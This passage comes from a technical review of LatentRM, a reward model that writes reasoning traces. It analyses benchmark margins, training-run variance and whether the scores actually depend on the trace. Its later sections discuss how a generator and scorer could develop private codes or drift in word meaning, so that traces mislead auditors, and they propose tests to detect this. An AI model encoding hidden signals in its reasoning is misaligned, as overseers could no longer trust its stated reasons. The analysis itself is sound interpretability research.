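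LatentRM beats MultitaskRM by 0.022 in log-likelihood, 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 points on PPE Correctness. On RM-Bench, it leads by 1.8 points in mathematics and safety, 0.9 in code and 0.3 in chat. On PPE, it leads by 0.2 to 0.7 points in four areas and trails by 0.9 in instruction following.

LatentRM's lead in eight of nine areas is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because all nine results come from the same two trained models. A lucky training run would raise most of LatentRM's scores together. RM-Bench has about 4,000 pairs, so the choice of pairs alone gives each model's score a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points. The difference between two models tested on the same pairs is usually more precise, but the 1.2-point margin doesn't include variation between training runs.

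Variation between training runs can be larger than sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed, and their scores varied by about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-question benchmark. Those runs trained language models for another task, so the figures don't carry over directly, but a gap of 1.1 points could plausibly disappear or reverse with another seed.

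Reward models also vary between training runs. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) examines ten reward models that were trained under identical conditions and scored answers from 1 to 20. Across the models, the variance of the gap between two answers' rewards averaged 2.37 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning. For a typical pair, the standard deviation was therefore about 1.5 points on chat and 0.3 on reasoning. This suggests that LatentRM's small lead in chat is probably less reliable than its lead in mathematics. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives means and standard deviations over three training runs of a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Similar figures for LatentRM and MultitaskRM would show whether the gap between them is real.

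Besides the generator's reward, the two models may also differ in their KL penalty, which discourages a generator from moving away from the original language model. Lee and colleagues state a penalty of 0.001 for the baselines but mention none for LatentRM. If LatentRM trained without one, its generator could move further from the original model, which could have helped or hurt.

Even with equal penalties, LatentRM and MultitaskRM would differ in two ways. LatentRM computes the generator's reward from the scalar rewards instead of the verbal scores, and it uses a log-probability instead of Kendall's tau. Another model could help separate these effects by rewarding its generator with Kendall's tau between the scalar rewards and the human ranking. If it performed as well as LatentRM, the benefit would come from using the scalar rewards. If it performed no better than MultitaskRM, the finer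 scale of the log-probability would be the more likely explanation.

LatentRM also has the best overall Kendall's tau on the held-out data, so, as Lee and colleagues point out, training a generator for tau did not produce the best tau. MultitaskRM's generator is trained to improve the tau of its verbal scores, not of the scalar rewards, which makes this result less surprising.

On the held-out data, safety is the only category where MultitaskRM has a better log-likelihood than LatentRM. Lee and colleagues suggest that LatentRM concentrates on conversation and mathematics because they dominate the training data. But MultitaskRM learned from the same data, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation. The form of the reward may also contribute. Kendall's tau always lies between −1 and 1, whereas an untrained scorer gives a ranking of two answers a log-probability of about −0.7 and a full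 ranking of eight about −10.6. Longer lists can therefore produce larger differences in log-probability between traces, and the mathematics data contain such lists. LatentRM's generator may learn more from them than from short safety comparisons. On RM-Bench, however, LatentRM leads MultitaskRM on safety by 95.1 to 93.3 per cent.

No other group appears to have published a replication of LatentRM as of early October 2026. EnGRICH, published that month by Li and colleagues, trains purely generative judges, so it does not test LatentRM's advantage over MultitaskRM.

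### Training a language model with the rewards

Lee and colleagues also used each reward model to train a copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps with GRPO. They sampled 200 prompts from each of their test sets, and a larger model, Qwen3.7-plus, judged which of two trained models gave the better answer. A statistical correction reduced the effect of the judge's preference for long answers.

| Opponent of the model trained with LatentRM | LatentRM's win rate, % |
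|---|---|
| Original model, without this training | 56.9 |
| Model trained with ScalarRM | 58.5 |
| Model trained with GenerativeRM | 51.5 |
| Model trained with MultitaskRM | 52.0 |

The five test sets together include about 1,000 comparisons per opponent, so each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. LatentRM clearly beat ScalarRM and the original model, but its results against GenerativeRM and MultitaskRM could be draws. By area, MultitaskRM's language model did better on safety and adversarial prompts, while LatentRM's did better on conversation, mathematics, and science and code. Each area has only 200 prompts, so the margin of error for these results is about 7 points.

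LatentRM's language model wrote the shortest answers of the four trained models, averaging 1,289 tokens, so it didn't win by writing more.

GenerativeRM did surprisingly well here for a model that scored 8 points below the hybrids on PPE Correctness. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the reward model with the highest benchmark score doesn't necessarily produce the best language model. They also found that results could get much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different model families. Such a mismatch can't explain the results here, because Lee and colleagues built everything from the same model.

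The language model trained with ScalarRM did worse against the one trained with LatentRM than the original model did. Lee and colleagues conclude that stable training requires explicit reasoning traces. Yang and colleagues' experiments on images and video cast doubt on this. Training with a reward model that scored answers separately was unstable and raised the win rate on one chat benchmark from 54.6 to only 55.8 per cent. Training with a reward model that scored the answers together and wrote no trace raised it to 60.2 per cent, and rewards increased steadily. Scoring answers separately could also explain ScalarRM's failure.

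### When the verbal scores are wrong

Lee and colleagues come closest to testing how the scorer uses the trace when they compare verbal scores with scalar rewards. For each test input, they took the answers that humans ranked best and worst. They subtracted the worst answer's verbal score from the best answer's, then did the same with the scalar rewards. A negative difference means the model ranked the two answers in the wrong order.

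Suppose LatentRM's trace for the coat problem gives Answer 1, the correct one, a verbal score of 6.0 and Answer 2 a score of 7.5. The verbal gap is −1.5. If the scalar rewards are 2.0 and 1.0, the scalar gap is +1.0, so the scalar rewards rank the correct answer higher despite the mistake in the verbal scores.

LatentRM recovered in this way often, and much more often than MultitaskRM. Lee and colleagues conclude that LatentRM uses the reasoning in the trace as evidence and doesn't just repeat its verbal scores. They suggest that the generator can concentrate on informative comments because LatentRM doesn't reward it for correct verbal scores.

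The first half of that conclusion is sound, because a scorer that only copied the verbal scores could never correct them. But the scorer also reads *x*, and may have recognised the better answer from that. In the coat example, the trace might correctly describe the wrong base in Answer 2 and then give careless scores, or it might praise Answer 2 throughout. The two gaps would be the same either way, although only the first trace contains anything that could help the scorer.

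Reading the comments on inputs where the scorer recovered would show how often those comments favour the right answer. ScalarRM could provide a second check because it never takes a trace as input. If it ranks most of the same inputs correctly, the scorer could have recovered from *x* alone. If it usually fails on them, the trace is a more likely explanation, though the scorer might still have benefited from seeing the answers together.

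LatentRM's higher recovery rate might also reflect which inputs each model gets wrong. MultitaskRM's generator is trained to give correct verbal scores, so its remaining mistakes are probably on hard inputs. LatentRM's generator isn't trained to do this, so it may also give wrong scores on easy ones. Suppose the two scorers are equally good, and each recovers on 30 per cent of hard inputs and 90 per cent of easy ones. If MultitaskRM's verbal scores are wrong on 10 hard inputs, it recovers on 3 of them, or 30 per cent. If LatentRM's are wrong on the same 10 and on 10 easy ones, it recovers on 12 of the 20, or 60 per cent.

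A fairer comparison would give both scorers the same traces. Lee and colleagues could run LatentRM's scorer on MultitaskRM's traces and MultitaskRM's scorer on LatentRM's traces, although each scorer might do worse on traces unlike those it was trained on.

When the verbal scores are right, LatentRM's scalar gaps are larger than MultitaskRM's, which Lee and colleagues describe as a clearer distinction between good and bad answers. But LatentRM's training encourages large gaps whether or not they are informative. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a Bradley–Terry reward to train models that judge images in *Think Before You Score*, and found that preferred scores kept rising and the others kept falling even after the order was correct. LatentRM's training rewards both the scorer and the generator for widening a correct gap, while MultitaskRM's does not reward the generator for this. The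 larger gaps are probably not just overconfidence, though, because log-likelihood heavily penalises large gaps in the wrong direction, and LatentRM's log-likelihood on held-out data is slightly better.

Recovery makes the rewards more accurate but the trace harder to audit. An auditor who sees a 6.0 for Answer 1 and a 7.5 for Answer 2 would expect training to favour answers like Answer 2, but the scalar rewards favour Answer 1. The trace then lacks sufficiency, because its clearest indication of the ranking, the verbal scores, is the reverse of the ranking given by the rewards. By this measure, MultitaskRM's trace may be the better guide to its rewards, because they reverse the ranking given by the verbal scores less often.

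An auditor can avoid this error by also checking the scalar rewards, and could use disagreements between them and the verbal scores to find inputs that need a closer look. A disagreement wouldn't show whether the verbal scores were outweighed by a comment in the trace or by something in the answers that the trace never mentions.

### Tests that could settle how the scorer uses the trace

Lee and colleagues report no experiment that changes the trace while keeping *x* fixed. An experimenter could run four such tests on the finished model, each time measuring the gap between two answers' scalar rewards before and after the change.

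| Change to the trace | If the reward gap stays about the same | If the reward gap changes |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate it by removing the comments | The scorer can do without them, perhaps because it can get the same information from *x* | The score depends on having comments, but not necessarily on their reasons |
| Swap it for a trace that favours the other answer | The scorer relies mainly on *x* | The score depends on the trace, though perhaps only on its tone or verbal scores |
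| Paraphrase it without changing its claims | The exact wording doesn't matter, or the scorer ignores the trace | The wording affects the score in ways a reader may not notice |
| Corrupt one decisive claim | The scorer ignores the claim or corrects it from *x* | That stated reason affects the score |

A truncation test of LatentRM's trace could delete only the text before the labels that introduce the verbal scores. The labels would have to stay because the scorer reads its rewards there. The verbal scores would need a separate test.

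The strongest evidence that the stated reasons matter would be a reward gap that stays the same when the reasons are paraphrased but changes when a decisive claim in them is changed. As with Terentowicz and colleagues' severity ratings, the best claims to edit are judgements that *x* doesn't determine, such as how much tone should count.

These tests measure something different from the missing control. The control would train a new scorer to read all the answers without a trace, which would show how well a model can do without one. That scorer might match LatentRM even if LatentRM's own scorer relies heavily on its traces. It's also possible that editing the traces would hardly change LatentRM's scores, even though writing traces during training had improved how its scorer reads *x*, as critiques did for Yang, Long and colleagues' image model.

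A simpler check, which needs no edited text, is to measure how much the reward gap varies across several traces for the same input, as with CLoud's repeated critiques. This spread would show how much the trace affects the score. Training already compares eight traces per input, so reporting the spread at the end of training would have required little extra work.

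## What likelihood training guarantees about the trace

LatentRM's training seems to support a simple argument for faithfulness. It rewards the generator for writing traces that make the human ranking more probable under the scorer, so the trained generator writes traces that have this effect. A trace can only have this effect if the scorer uses it, so the score depends on the trace. Since the trace is in plain English, the score depends on the reasons a person would find in it.

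Only the description of the reward is true by construction. Lee and colleagues claim that their method "tightly couples" reasoning and scoring, but they don't make this argument. Readers can check most of it by working out what follows from the published objective, the average of log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) over the traces the generator writes, though Lee and colleagues don't do this themselves.

### What a trace can add to the input

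The generator sees only *x* when it writes the trace, and the annotator ranked the answers without seeing the trace. Once *x* is known, the trace therefore contains no further information about the human ranking:

$$I(y;z\mid x)=0$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The result does not conflict with the posterior, under which some traces become more likely once the label is known. The posterior follows from the model, which treats the ranking as if someone had produced it after reading the trace.

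A scorer with unlimited computing power would therefore gain nothing from the trace. If 80 per cent of annotators would prefer Answer 1 in the coat example, the best possible scorer gives that preference a probability of 0.8 after every trace, and its average log-likelihood is −0.500. A scorer that gives 0.9 after half the traces and 0.7 after the other half averages −0.535. It does worse because it reacts to differences between traces that carry no information about the annotators.

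Real scorers have limited computing power, and a trace can help them by doing work they can't do, such as the division in the coat problem. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) developed a measure of how much information a reader with limited computing power can use. They give the example of an intercepted message in code. Decoding it adds no information in the ordinary sense, but a reader can predict much more from the plain text.

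Their definition starts with a predictive family 𝒱, the set of predictors available, such as every scorer that a given network could become through training. *H*_𝒱(*y* | *x*) is the lowest average penalty, −log *p*(*y*), that any member of the family can achieve from *x*. *Data Checklist* (2024) and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describe a conditional version, which measures what one input adds to another. For a trace, it is

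$$I_{\mathcal V}(z\to y\mid x)=H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid x)-H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid x,z)$$

Suppose annotators always prefer the correct answer to problems like the coat problem. If the best available scorer gives that answer probability 0.6 from *x* alone and 0.9 once the division is written out, the trace adds ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 = 0.405 nats of usable information. If the family of scorers were unlimited, the trace would add zero, because some scorer in the family would already give the correct answer probability 1 from *x* alone.

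Measuring this for LatentRM would require comparing it with a scorer that reads all the answers together but uses no trace, a control that its experiments lack.

Usable information also depends on the best available predictor rather than on the particular scorer being used. Xu and colleagues require every predictive family to include predictors that ignore the extra input, a condition they call optional ignorance. This ensures that extra input never makes the best predictor worse. LatentRM's scorer can also ignore the trace, so a trace can contain a lot of usable information and still have no effect on the score.

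The independence derived above concerns the human ranking, which never depends on the trace once *x* is known. It doesn't settle whether the scalar rewards depend on the trace.

If a trace helps only by supplying computation the scorer lacks, scores should depend on it most where the scorer can't score well without it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that answer questions in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks and rewarded only its final answers. They measured how much the trace mattered with a truncation test at every token.

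The trace became less important on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 18 tasks its importance ended below 0.1, where 0 means that truncating the trace has no effect. Its importance rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, or better, on the tasks where the trace had ended up both unimportant and uninformative to an outside reader.

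The result doesn't transfer directly to LatentRM, because it came from a single network that wrote both the reasoning and the answer, and was rewarded according to whether the answer was right. Truncating a trace can also underestimate its effect when the model fills in the missing steps. Even so, training can evidently improve the outcome a great deal without making it depend more on the trace.

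### Why the objective doesn't reward sensitivity to the trace

LatentRM's lower bound falls short of the true log-likelihood by

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\log p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)\bigr]$$

This gap is zero only when the scorer gives the human ranking the same probability after every trace the generator might write. When the probabilities vary a little, the gap is about half their variance divided by the square of their mean. So if two models give the human ranking the same average probability, the objective favours the one whose probability varies less from trace to trace.

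The exact likelihood doesn't penalize variation between traces, but it doesn't reward it either, since it depends only on the average probability. The multi-sample bound in Tang and colleagues' *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) falls between the single-sample bound and the exact likelihood. A limited scorer may still predict better by reacting to differences between traces, for example by being confident only after traces that finish the calculation. The objective would then reward the better predictions, not the reaction that produced them.

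A score that doesn't vary across sampled traces can still depend on something they all contain. Suppose the generator writes eight traces for the coat problem, and all of them include the division. Two invented scorers give the human ranking these probabilities:

| Scorer | After each of the eight traces | After a trace with the division removed |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the result of the division from the trace | 0.9 | 0.55 |
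| Works out the division from *x* | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both scorers get an average log-probability of −0.105, and the bound is exact for both. Only the first scorer needs the trace, but the training objective has the same value for both if the generator always includes the division.

Likelihood training only constrains the score for traces that the generator is likely to write for a given input. Swapping in another input's trace, or corrupting a decisive claim, creates an input-trace pair that was rare or absent in training. However high the likelihood is, it doesn't determine what score that pair will get.

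Comparing rewards across several traces for the same input is a simpler check, but it is also limited by content that all the traces share. If the rewards are close, the scorer could be ignoring the trace or relying on that shared content.

### What happens when the scorer ignores the trace

If the score doesn't depend on the trace, every valid trace for an input gets the same reward and therefore an advantage of zero. The generator can still learn to follow the template, but gets no signal about what to write in it.

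If the scorer ignores the traces, it can then continue to ignore them. The generator's traces don't improve because they don't affect the score, and without better traces, training does little to make the scorer use them. The scorer can still learn to use the existing traces if they already contain something it can easily use, since its own training would reward that.

A similar failure, called posterior collapse, occurs in variational autoencoders, which compress an item, such as a sentence, into a latent variable and then reconstruct the item from it. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues trained one whose decoder predicted each word from the latent variable and the correct previous words. In nearly all ordinary training runs, the latent variable contained no information about the sentence. The decoder could predict words well from the previous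 words, which were easier to learn from. Once it ignored the latent variable, almost no training signal reached the encoder, the part of the model that produces that variable.

The latent variable carried more information when the decoder was weaker. With an unrestricted decoder and two changes to the training method, it carried about 2 nats per sentence, and the model predicted test sentences no better than an ordinary language model. When the researchers removed the previous words from the decoder's input, the latent variable carried about 15 nats, and the model predicted sentences better than an equally restricted language model, with a negative log-likelihood of 125 compared with 135. LatentRM's scorer has full access to *x*, much as the unrestricted decoder had access to the previous words.

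A good likelihood doesn't rule out collapse. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) used data created from a known latent variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with each observation. An autoencoder trained on the usual lower bound reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but its latent variable carried only 0.0002 nats. When the same model was trained to carry 0.5 nats, it reproduced the data equally well and recovered nearly the true latent variable. Dozens of runs from different starting points gave essentially the same results. The likelihood measures how well a model predicts the data, and a powerful enough decoder can predict equally well with or without the latent variable.

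The analogy with LatentRM is imperfect. An autoencoder computes its latent variable from the item that the decoder has to reproduce, whereas LatentRM's generator is not given the ranking. Researchers also often attribute collapse to the KL term in the bound, which penalises a latent variable for carrying information about the data, and that term is zero in LatentRM. Collapse is still possible without it. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (2020) cites work by Lucas and colleagues showing that training can settle on a collapsed solution even when it maximises the exact likelihood. Collapse may also be harder to notice in LatentRM, because a KL term near zero reveals it in an autoencoder, but LatentRM's KL term is always zero.

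The closest evidence from language models comes from Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They rewarded reasoning traces by the log-probability of a reference answer, the same form of reward that LatentRM uses. The same update also directly trained the model to give the reference answer, much as LatentRM trains its scorer. The traces became shorter early in training in every setting. They grew longer again on mathematics problems with short, checkable answers, but stayed very short on long proofs and general instructions, where the model did about as well as one trained to answer without reasoning.

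Rewarding length or adding a KL penalty kept the traces long but hurt performance. The model had apparently learned to predict the long answers without much help from its traces.

It is unclear which result better predicts how LatentRM behaves. A human ranking is short, like the mathematics answers, but many preferences can be predicted from an answer's style without reasoning. LatentRM's traces also can't shrink in the same way, because the template requires an evaluation of every answer.

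Collapse would be hard to notice by reading the traces. An autoencoder's unused latent variable is random noise, but LatentRM's generator starts as a capable chat model. If the scorer ignored the traces from the beginning, the generator would keep writing the fluent evaluations it could already write before training. Developers couldn't diagnose collapse from the advantages alone either, because the advantages approach zero both when the scorer ignores the traces and when training succeeds and every trace is equally helpful.

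Complete collapse seems unlikely in LatentRM because the scorer takes its rewards from positions in the trace just after the evaluations, where a language model's hidden state normally reflects the text just before it. Partial neglect is more plausible. For example, the scorer might use the trace for arithmetic but rely on *x* for tone and safety. Lee and colleagues' published results don't show how much of the trace's content the scorer neglects.

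### Text that means something different to the scorer

Even if the score depends strongly on the trace, the scorer may not be responding to what the words mean to a person. It can use any feature of the text that helps predict the ranking, and training rewards the generator for any text that leads the scorer to predict that ranking correctly.

The objective can't distinguish ordinary language from a private code. Imagine a rule that exchanges "correct" and "incorrect" wherever they occur in a trace. One generator writes normally, and a second writes the same traces with the two words exchanged. If the second generator's scorer also treats each word as the other, every ranking keeps the probability it had before. The same holds for any rule *π* that replaces each trace with a different one and can be reversed:

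$$p_{\theta'}(\pi(z)\mid x)=p_\theta(z\mid x),\quad p_{\varphi'}(y\mid x,\pi(z))=p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)\;\Rightarrow\;p'(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$$

The template excludes rules that would break the required format, but not rules that change words inside the comments. In the coat example, the second generator would call Answer 2 correct, and its scorer would lower Answer 2's reward because of that. The reward would depend causally on the trace, but an auditor would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

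Researchers have found something like this in simpler systems. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) examines models in which a generator selects a few words from a text and a predictor sees only those words. Both parts train to predict the text's label. In the paper's example, a generator that can already tell the label can select the first word of the text for one label and the last word for the other. The predictor then gets every label right although the selected words explain nothing, a failure the paper calls degeneration.

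The researchers produced a milder case with reviews of how beers look. When they limited the generator to very short selections, it tended to choose colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of the reviews begin by describing colour, so the generator could use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. The predictor reached 76.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.3 per cent for a model that read the whole review, so the apparent code didn't generalise well. When they also penalised the generator for leaving useful words unselected, it chose phrases such as "thick lacing", and accuracy rose to 80.4 per cent.

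Degeneration got worse when the generator first predicted the label and then used its prediction to select words. On a balanced set of beer reviews, this raised the predictor's accuracy from 81.4 to 87.0 per cent. But it also raised the accuracy of a separate classifier that read only the unselected words, from 74.6 to 85.8 per cent. The generator had left out much of the evidence, yet the predictor could still infer the label from its selections.

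This matters for LatentRM because its generator, though not shown the label, may still be able to predict it from *x*. The generator could then encode that prediction in the text it writes, for example by putting a certain criterion first, writing a longer comment about one answer, or choosing a particular adjective. Free text can encode a prediction in far more ways than a selection of existing words can.

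In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation a Trojan if it carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect. For each of three systems that select words and then predict a label, they trained a separate classifier to guess the system's prediction from the positions of the selected words alone. For one system, the classifier was right 69.1 per cent of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50 per cent, and 41.4 per cent on news topics, where chance is 25 per cent. On another dataset, it did no better than chance for that system. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the positions could have carried a signal, but this doesn't prove that the predictor used it.

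They also describe a failure that needs no code, called a dominant selector. In their invented example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is short. The generator classifies the review as negative because "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, but it selects the word "disappointed". The predictor interprets that word in its normal sense and predicts a negative label. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction, even though the predictor never receives either word.

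Similarly, the length of Answer 2 could lead LatentRM's generator to criticise the answer's tone. Editing that comment would correctly show that the score depends on it, but not why the generator wrote it. Testing for this requires changing the answer's length and checking whether the generator's comments about tone change too.

### Reasons to expect ordinary language

Several features of LatentRM make private codes less likely than the objective alone would suggest. None of these features follows from the objective, so it would take experiments to show whether they are enough to prevent private codes. Lee and colleagues report no such experiments.

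The generator and the scorer start as copies of the same chat model, so the generator already writes ordinary English and the scorer's hidden states already reflect its ordinary meaning. If a trace describes a serious error in Answer 2, the scorer can quickly learn to use that description, whereas the two parts would have to develop a code through trial and error. They have little time to do so, since LatentRM makes only one pass through its training data, about 340 updates. The beer-review models were small recurrent networks without a chat model's command of language, so their failures may be weak evidence about LatentRM.

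The starting point makes a complete exchange of meanings very unlikely. It does less to prevent gradual drift, in which words keep their meanings but acquire an extra association. For example, the generator might use "comprehensive" slightly more often for the answer it predicts will lose, and the scorer could learn to treat the word as evidence against that answer. A KL penalty would discourage drift, but LatentRM may have been trained without one. Longer training would give drift more time. A paraphrase test could reveal it.

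The fixed template also makes a hidden signal somewhat less likely, because the generator can convey its ratings openly through verbal scores such as 9.0 and 2.0. But the template fixes only the structure of a trace, so the comments can still be false. They could also be irrelevant to the final score if the scorer relied mainly on the verbal scores. LatentRM's recovery from wrong verbal scores shows that it doesn't simply copy them, but doesn't show that it uses the comments.

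Limited capacity is probably the best reason to expect meaningful traces on hard problems. The scorer can't write anything down, but the generator can. To find the error in a long solution, the generator may have to write intermediate results and reread them later in the trace. It learned to do this in ordinary language and notation, so a private code would have to work for its own reasoning as well as for the scorer. However, once the generator has worked out which answer is better, it could signal the result without the scorer using any of the steps.

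This reason is much weaker when the generator can predict the preference without reasoning. Both the generator and the scorer can detect a friendly tone or an obvious refusal immediately, so the trace would add little usable information, and its comments could be accurate, irrelevant or misleading with almost no effect on the likelihood. If capacity keeps traces meaningful, editing a decisive step should change LatentRM's rewards more often on difficult mathematics than on conversation or safety. Making comparable edits in each area would test this prediction on the finished model. Restricting what the scorer can take from *x* would be a more reliable safeguard, though the beer-review models show that a code can develop even when the predictor receives only the generator's selection.

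## Making the score depend on the trace by design

If a scorer never receives *x*, nothing in *x* can affect the score except through the trace. A less drastic option is to keep *x* as an input to the scorer but reward traces that change the outcome. Researchers have tested both approaches almost entirely on models that classify texts or solve problems, not on reward models.

Both go further than Proof-Before-Preference, which instructs the judge to score from its notes alone but leaves the texts it is judging in the prompt.

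### Predictors that read only selected words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a generator that selects words from a text and a predictor that receives only those words. One task was to predict a reviewer's rating of a beer's appearance, smell or palate. The training data didn't show which words to select, so the researchers treated the selection as a latent variable. They trained both parts to minimise the average of this cost over sampled selections:

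$$\text{cost}=\lVert f(z,x)-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert z\rVert+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

Here *z*ₜ is 1 if the generator selects word *t* and 0 if not, and *f*(*z*, *x*) is the rating predicted from the selected words. The λ₁ term penalises each selected word. The λ₂ term penalises each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases. The total penalty is 6λ₁ + 2λ₂ for a six-word phrase in the middle of a review and 6λ₁ + 12λ₂ for six scattered words. As in LatentRM, the generator learns through REINFORCE.

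For appearance, the generator selected 14 per cent of the words, and 96.3 per cent of those came from sentences that people had marked as describing appearance. The second figure measures agreement with people. The architecture makes the selection affect the prediction whether or not people would have selected the same words.

Despite this restriction, the predicted ratings were nearly as accurate as those of a network given whole reviews. In a second task, finding similar questions on a technical forum, a selection of 11.6 per cent of the words scored 54.6 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality. The full text of the question scored 53.0, so discarding most of an input can evidently help when most of it is irrelevant.

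Researchers commonly call such a selection faithful because it is provably the predictor's only input. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this isn't enough. They counted commas, dashes, capital letters and similar features in the words that Lei and colleagues' model selected, and trained a classifier to guess the model's decision from the counts. The classifier was right for 57.8 per cent of film reviews, compared with 51.2 per cent when it used counts from the whole review. The selection had made these features more informative about the decision, but this doesn't prove that the predictor used them.

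Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order of steps, called predict-select-verify. The model first decides from the full text. A selector then picks out evidence, and the model must reach the same decision from that evidence alone. This keeps the original model's accuracy. Applied to a reward model, the procedure would check that the trace is enough for the scorer to reach the same score. But the score couldn't depend on the trace, because it would be computed first.

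### Answering without the question

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) applies the same restriction to free text. A language model reads a question and writes a trace of at most 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the task. The model then predicts the answer from the trace alone, with the question removed. The term "Markovian" refers to processes whose next state depends only on the current one.

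The reward for a trace is the log-probability of the correct answer given that trace, minus the log-probability that the original model assigns to the correct answer given its own trace. Training also includes a KL penalty. The researchers trained a comparison model that could still see the question when it answered. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Questions | Before training | Trace only | Question and trace |
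|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU, a wide range of subjects | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP, short arithmetic problems | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Average | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

Most of the 3.6-point average loss comes from MMLU. Without it, the loss is 1.2 points. The multiple-choice format can't be the reason, since ARC-Challenge uses it too. Perhaps 150 tokens are too few to convey what matters in some MMLU questions. The loss on GSM8K is partly due to the training recipe, since a trace-only variant with a simpler gradient reached 62.2 per cent there, though it did worse on MMLU.

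Viteri and colleagues also damaged the traces by deleting tokens, cutting off either end, or replacing characters or digits. On ARC-Challenge, the trace-only model's accuracy fell by an average of 25.0 points more than the comparison model's, and on GSM8K by 5.3 points more. Some of this difference arises simply because the comparison model could still read the question. Replacing digits is the kind of damage most like a false claim, since it leaves the sentences readable, but there the difference between the two models averaged only 0.5 points.

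As Llama's training continued, its traces also made the correct answers more probable for other models that were given them, including Mistral, Phi-3.5 and the much weaker GPT-2. This is good evidence against a private code, because those models had no chance to learn one. However, a trace that just stated the answer would pass the same test.

The researchers claim only that the trace is sufficient for the answer. The model could still work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it.

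### A reward model that scores from the trace alone

In a trace-only version of LatentRM, the generator would still read the prompt and answers, but the scorer would read only *z*. The training objective would become

$$\max_{\theta,\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p_\varphi(y\mid z)\bigr]$$

In a swap test, a trace-only judge would give the same score after a given trace regardless of which answer the trace came from, so the input would have no direct effect on the score.

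The restriction also means that a trace-only scorer can beat chance only if it depends on the trace. With two answers in random order, such a scorer could do no better by ignoring the trace than to give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a log-likelihood of −0.693. LatentRM's scorer can do much better than that from *x* alone.

The score might still not depend on the reasons in the trace. LatentRM's traces can be long, and its template encourages quotation. The generator could copy both coat answers into the trace, and the scorer could judge those copies and ignore the comments. To prevent this, developers would need to limit the trace's length or blank out long quotations. The scorer could also rely on just the verbal scores, 9.0 and 2.0. Developers could replace those numbers with placeholders before the scorer reads the trace.

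LatentRM's scalar rewards often rank answers correctly when its verbal scores don't, but the correction may come from *x*. Testing a trace-only model with the verbal scores left in would settle whether the rest of the trace can supply the correction, because any correction would have to come from there.

The main drawback is that the scorer could no longer check the trace against the answers. Suppose the comments identify the better answer 85 per cent of the time, and a scorer reading *x* directly identifies it 75 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When the two agree, they are right 94 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the comments are right 65 per cent of the time. A scorer that sees both can adjust the reward gap to match, while a trace-only scorer cannot tell these cases apart. Both scorers would pick the same answer every time, but the average log-likelihood would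 be −0.423 for the trace-only scorer, compared with −0.354 for the other. The loss could therefore barely show in benchmark accuracy and still matter in reinforcement learning, where the size of the gap affects the update.

No published reward model appears to compute its scalar reward from a written trace alone. The nearest is probably CB-RM, described in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), which bases the reward on its estimates of named qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. An auditor can see those estimates, but they aren't written reasoning, so a high value for correctness doesn't show which step the model checked.

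*MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a more typical design. Its scoring head is meant to base rewards on a critique, but it also receives the prompt and response, so the score need not depend on the critique. The head also trains on reference critiques but then uses the model's own, which creates the same off-policy mismatch that CLoud would have without its second step.

Removing *x* from the scorer doesn't guarantee that the trace gives the real reasons for the score. The generator still reads *x*, so something the trace never mentions, such as an answer's length, could shape its comments. The generator and scorer could also learn to use words in the trace as signals unrelated to their ordinary meaning.

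Developers could test for a code by giving the traces to readers who took no part in the training. Mikhailov and colleagues' instructions would suit this test, because they told people to identify the preference a text expresses, not to judge whether it is correct, and to answer "can't tell" if the text leaves its trade-offs unresolved. If readers often identified one preference and the score reflected another, the scorer would be using the words differently from how people read them.

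### Rewards for causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues' *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* leaves the architecture alone and changes the reward. Its measure of Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) cuts the trace after every token and compares the probability of the model's answer at that point, *p*ₖ, with its probability after the full trace, *p*_T:

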